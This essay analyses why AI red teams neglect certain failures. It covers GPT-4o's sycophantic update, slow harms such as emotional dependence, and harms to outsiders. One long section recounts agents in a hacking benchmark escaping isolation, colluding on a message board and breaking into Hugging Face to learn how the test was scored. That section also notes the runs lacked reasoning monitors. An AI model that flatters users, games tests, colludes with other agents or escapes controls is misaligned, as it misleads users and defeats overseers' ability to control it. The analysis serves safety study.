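Some of the staff who talked to the new version of GPT-4o thought it "felt" slightly off. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers didn't explicitly report it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the new version, so OpenAI released it despite a few people's unease.

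OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A trial that measures whether users like a model is a particularly bad way to catch flattery, because many users like this failure. Here the trial did harm, because its favourable result outweighed the testers' doubts. OpenAI could count users' approval but not its testers' unease, and it acted on the approval, which is an example of the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

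The case is strong evidence that OpenAI wasn't systematically checking for flattery before a release, but weaker evidence about why, because the account is OpenAI's own and a missing test is a more comfortable explanation than, say, a wish to keep people chatting for longer. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers looked good. Its September 2026 system card for Astra had no section on flattery, so outsiders can't easily tell how well it has kept the promise.

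### Rare and unreliable failures

Bounty programmes set reproducibility thresholds, so testers who need a bounty have a strong reason to drop a failure that happens once in fifty attempts. Meta, for example, excludes AI flaws that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Short testing windows also discourage evaluators from searching for rare failures.

But the evaluators with the most computing power do look for rare failures. UK AISI and Apollo Research both reported misbehaviour by Astra in fewer than one run in a hundred, too rare to earn a bounty under a 50% rule. Rare failures are therefore neglected mainly by people paid for each finding.

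The remaining gap is in everyday use. Running one task 10,000 times teaches an evaluator a lot about that task, but it won't reveal that an assistant gives a patient dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000. Only the developer sees enough conversations to notice such a failure, and whether it does depends on what its monitors are built to detect. A monitor built to detect weapons requests will miss dangerous advice about blood thinners in a friendly chat.

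### Harms that build up over months

Almost every incentive discourages red teams from looking for slow harms. A study of dependence can't fit into a three-day window, takes far longer than a jailbreak paper, and seldom produces anything a bounty programme would accept. Incident records are also likely to miss these harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependence, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems rarely lead to a reportable event. Its reports all came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none contained a child's own account.

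Developers have a similar problem with their own data. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer, but not whether they have stopped calling their friends.

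Some people have done this work. The same forum post links to a randomised study of chatbots' psychological effects by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, and OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard tests. But those tests use simulated users, who can't become lonely. Of all the classes considered here, slow harm is the one red teams most plausibly neglect, partly because red teaming is the wrong method for finding it. A long study of real users, with their consent, would be a better use of the money than more hours of probing.

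### The break-in at Hugging Face

Failures that involve many agents, or the testing system itself, were easy to ignore until July 2026. At the time, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. It ran the agents with weaker safeguards than those in its products, and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. The agents got around those controls and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network.

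Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that turned to the board had tasks that the benchmark's creators had unintentionally made impossible. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents joined the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass it anyway.

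The benchmark was part of the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Removing them might have prevented much of the trouble. But a test of hacking ability needs some tasks that are too hard for current models, and very hard tasks are difficult to distinguish from impossible ones.

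METR didn't investigate whether anyone at OpenAI had been assigned to look for such a failure. The two organisations had agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. The organisations excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether there was a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI responded.

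According to OpenAI, its monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the break-in happened. The company also says that one team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what the agents' communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool also raised an alarm on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

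Several people saw parts of the failure, apparently while doing other jobs, such as measuring the models' abilities or keeping the network secure. No published account mentions anyone whose job was to check whether agents in separate tests might start to cooperate, though such a person may have existed. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, we can't tell why the warnings went no further.

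Monitoring takes computing power and staff time, and a developer will probably use these first where a failure would reach its customers, which leaves out internal evaluations. Outside evaluators were unlikely to fill the gap, since they often tested only finished models. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident, but it suggests that a failure to use existing tools mattered more than a lack of them.

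Running more agents also makes a rare failure more likely to occur. The evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents, and one of them set up the main message board used in the attack. If one agent in 10,000 would do this, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 would. Testers who ran agents one at a time would almost never see it.

Developers no longer ignore this class of failure. Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. OpenAI now requires monitoring for training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. All of this came after the break-in, which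 fits the wider pattern of developers choosing what to test in response to incidents.

It is less clear that anyone will look for the causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that outsiders would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier cases. METR got only some of this access. It also acknowledged that a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this concern affected its judgement while drafting, although it stands by its conclusions.

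### People who are neither customers nor developers

Hugging Face could report the attack publicly and demand answers from OpenAI. Most outsiders harmed by an AI system have much less influence. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. That month, Google's Gemini chatbot also told a student to die. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked what Google's parent company, Alphabet, had told American investors about such risks. In its filings before and after the chatbot incident, Alphabet warned about that kind of harm but didn't mention the kind the news sites suffered.

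The two cases come from a comparison of 9,001 incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after them, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk. Half of the incidents involved a type that the company disclosed neither before nor after. The gap between types was enormous:

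| Kind of harm | Share of incidents whose risk type companies disclosed |
| --- | --- |
| System failures, including errors, false information and attacks | 67% |
| Harm to social systems, including the news, democracy and the distribution of power | 2% |

The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Language models did most of the classification, and their labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample. Looser matching would reduce the gap, but 26% of the incidents would still have no match even if any mention of any AI harm counted as one.

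A company may test for harms that it never mentions in its filings to investors. But the results do show which harms companies expect to pay for, and by Ross Anderson's argument, those are the harms they will spend money to find. Allmendinger and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that no single person can hold a company to account for a harm that falls on everyone.

The harms that AI red teams neglect are diffuse ones, which spread small losses over many people and involve no disaster that a law or a safety framework names. Harms to outsiders are not always neglected, and red teams already spend much of their time on some of them. The victims of a biological weapon or a cyberattack would mostly be neither customers nor developers, yet no class of harm gets more specialist attention.

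Testing can put outsiders at risk. Axios reported that when Chris Canal of EquiStamp worried about having to buy unpublished vulnerabilities for a benchmark, one frontier developer suggested letting its model search the open internet for new ones instead. That would save the developer money and shift some of the risk to whoever runs the affected software.

### Other explanations for neglect

These gaps may also exist because some failures are hard to measure, and a developer that wanted to find them might not know how. This is a good explanation for emotional dependence but not for flattery. OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process within days of withdrawing the update, so a lack of methods can't have been the main obstacle. Measurement also gets easier with funding, so if a class of failures has received little money for years, the lack of a good test may be a result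 of the neglect as well as a cause.

Another explanation is that someone else is already looking for these failures. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact from the 2026 edition of their report to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI. They intended the report to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. This division of labour is sensible and may well work for bias, but it can leave a class of failures with nobody responsible for it, or with people who can't act on what they find. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance in April 2025, but nobody has described them as having any part in the decision to release the update.

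The two OpenAI cases also suggest that too little search does not fully explain neglect. Testers sensed that GPT-4o was off, and a team saw the message board about six weeks before the attack. More searching would probably have helped, but so would giving these people the power to stop a release or an evaluation. Launch dates and good test results discourage managers from acting on a vague warning, much as acceptance rules discourage bounty hunters from submitting one.

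The best rival explanation is severity. Developers might search hardest for weapons and cyberattacks simply because those could kill the most people. A version of the expected-pay formula helps to test this:

harm prevented per hour = p × f × H / h

As before, p is the chance of finding a flaw within h hours. The chance that the developer fixes the flaw, f, replaces the chance of acceptance, and the harm that the fix prevents, H, replaces the reward. Neglecting a class of flaws is a mistake when it ranks low on pay but high on harm prevented.

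In Anthropic's public challenge, testers found about one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours. Suppose the developer fixes every jailbreak found, and each fix removes a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Each fix then saves one life on average, so each hour of searching saves 1/3,700 of a life. A search for flattery in medical conversations would save as many lives per hour if testers found a dangerous pattern every 370 hours and one in ten of those discoveries saved a life.

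Apart from the 3,700 hours, these numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Someone who gives weapons extra weight because a catastrophe can't be undone would also reject an equal trade. Still, the comparison shows that developers can't decide where to search by severity alone. They also need to consider how many flaws testers will find in the next hour, and testers may find the most in the first few hours they spend on a neglected class. A developer could reasonably spend a hundred times as long on weapons as on flattery, but spending no time on flattery is much harder to justify.

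### When neglect is a reasonable choice

Bounty programmes are right not to pay for another report of an invented citation, or for a report of a single strange reply that does no harm and never recurs. Such reports take up a reviewer's time, and the developer learns almost nothing from them.

Red teams can also reasonably skip harms that probing can't reveal. A red team could not have learned from any number of prompts how a change in search rankings would affect newspapers in Turkey. Economists and journalists with access to traffic data could have found out, and a company that cared about the answer should have asked them.

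The case for leaving bias to outsiders is weaker. A bounty programme can reasonably exclude bias, since academics already publish broad tests for it without payment, but a developer that stops measuring bias in its own models loses the chance to catch it during training.

Neglect is hardest to defend when a developer has seen a warning and already has the means to search. OpenAI's monitors could have covered the ExploitGym runs in July 2026, and testing GPT-4o for flattery would have cost very little compared with training it. A developer in that position can use a few days of staff time and computing power to investigate the warning before the next release, without taking hours away from red teaming for weapons risks.
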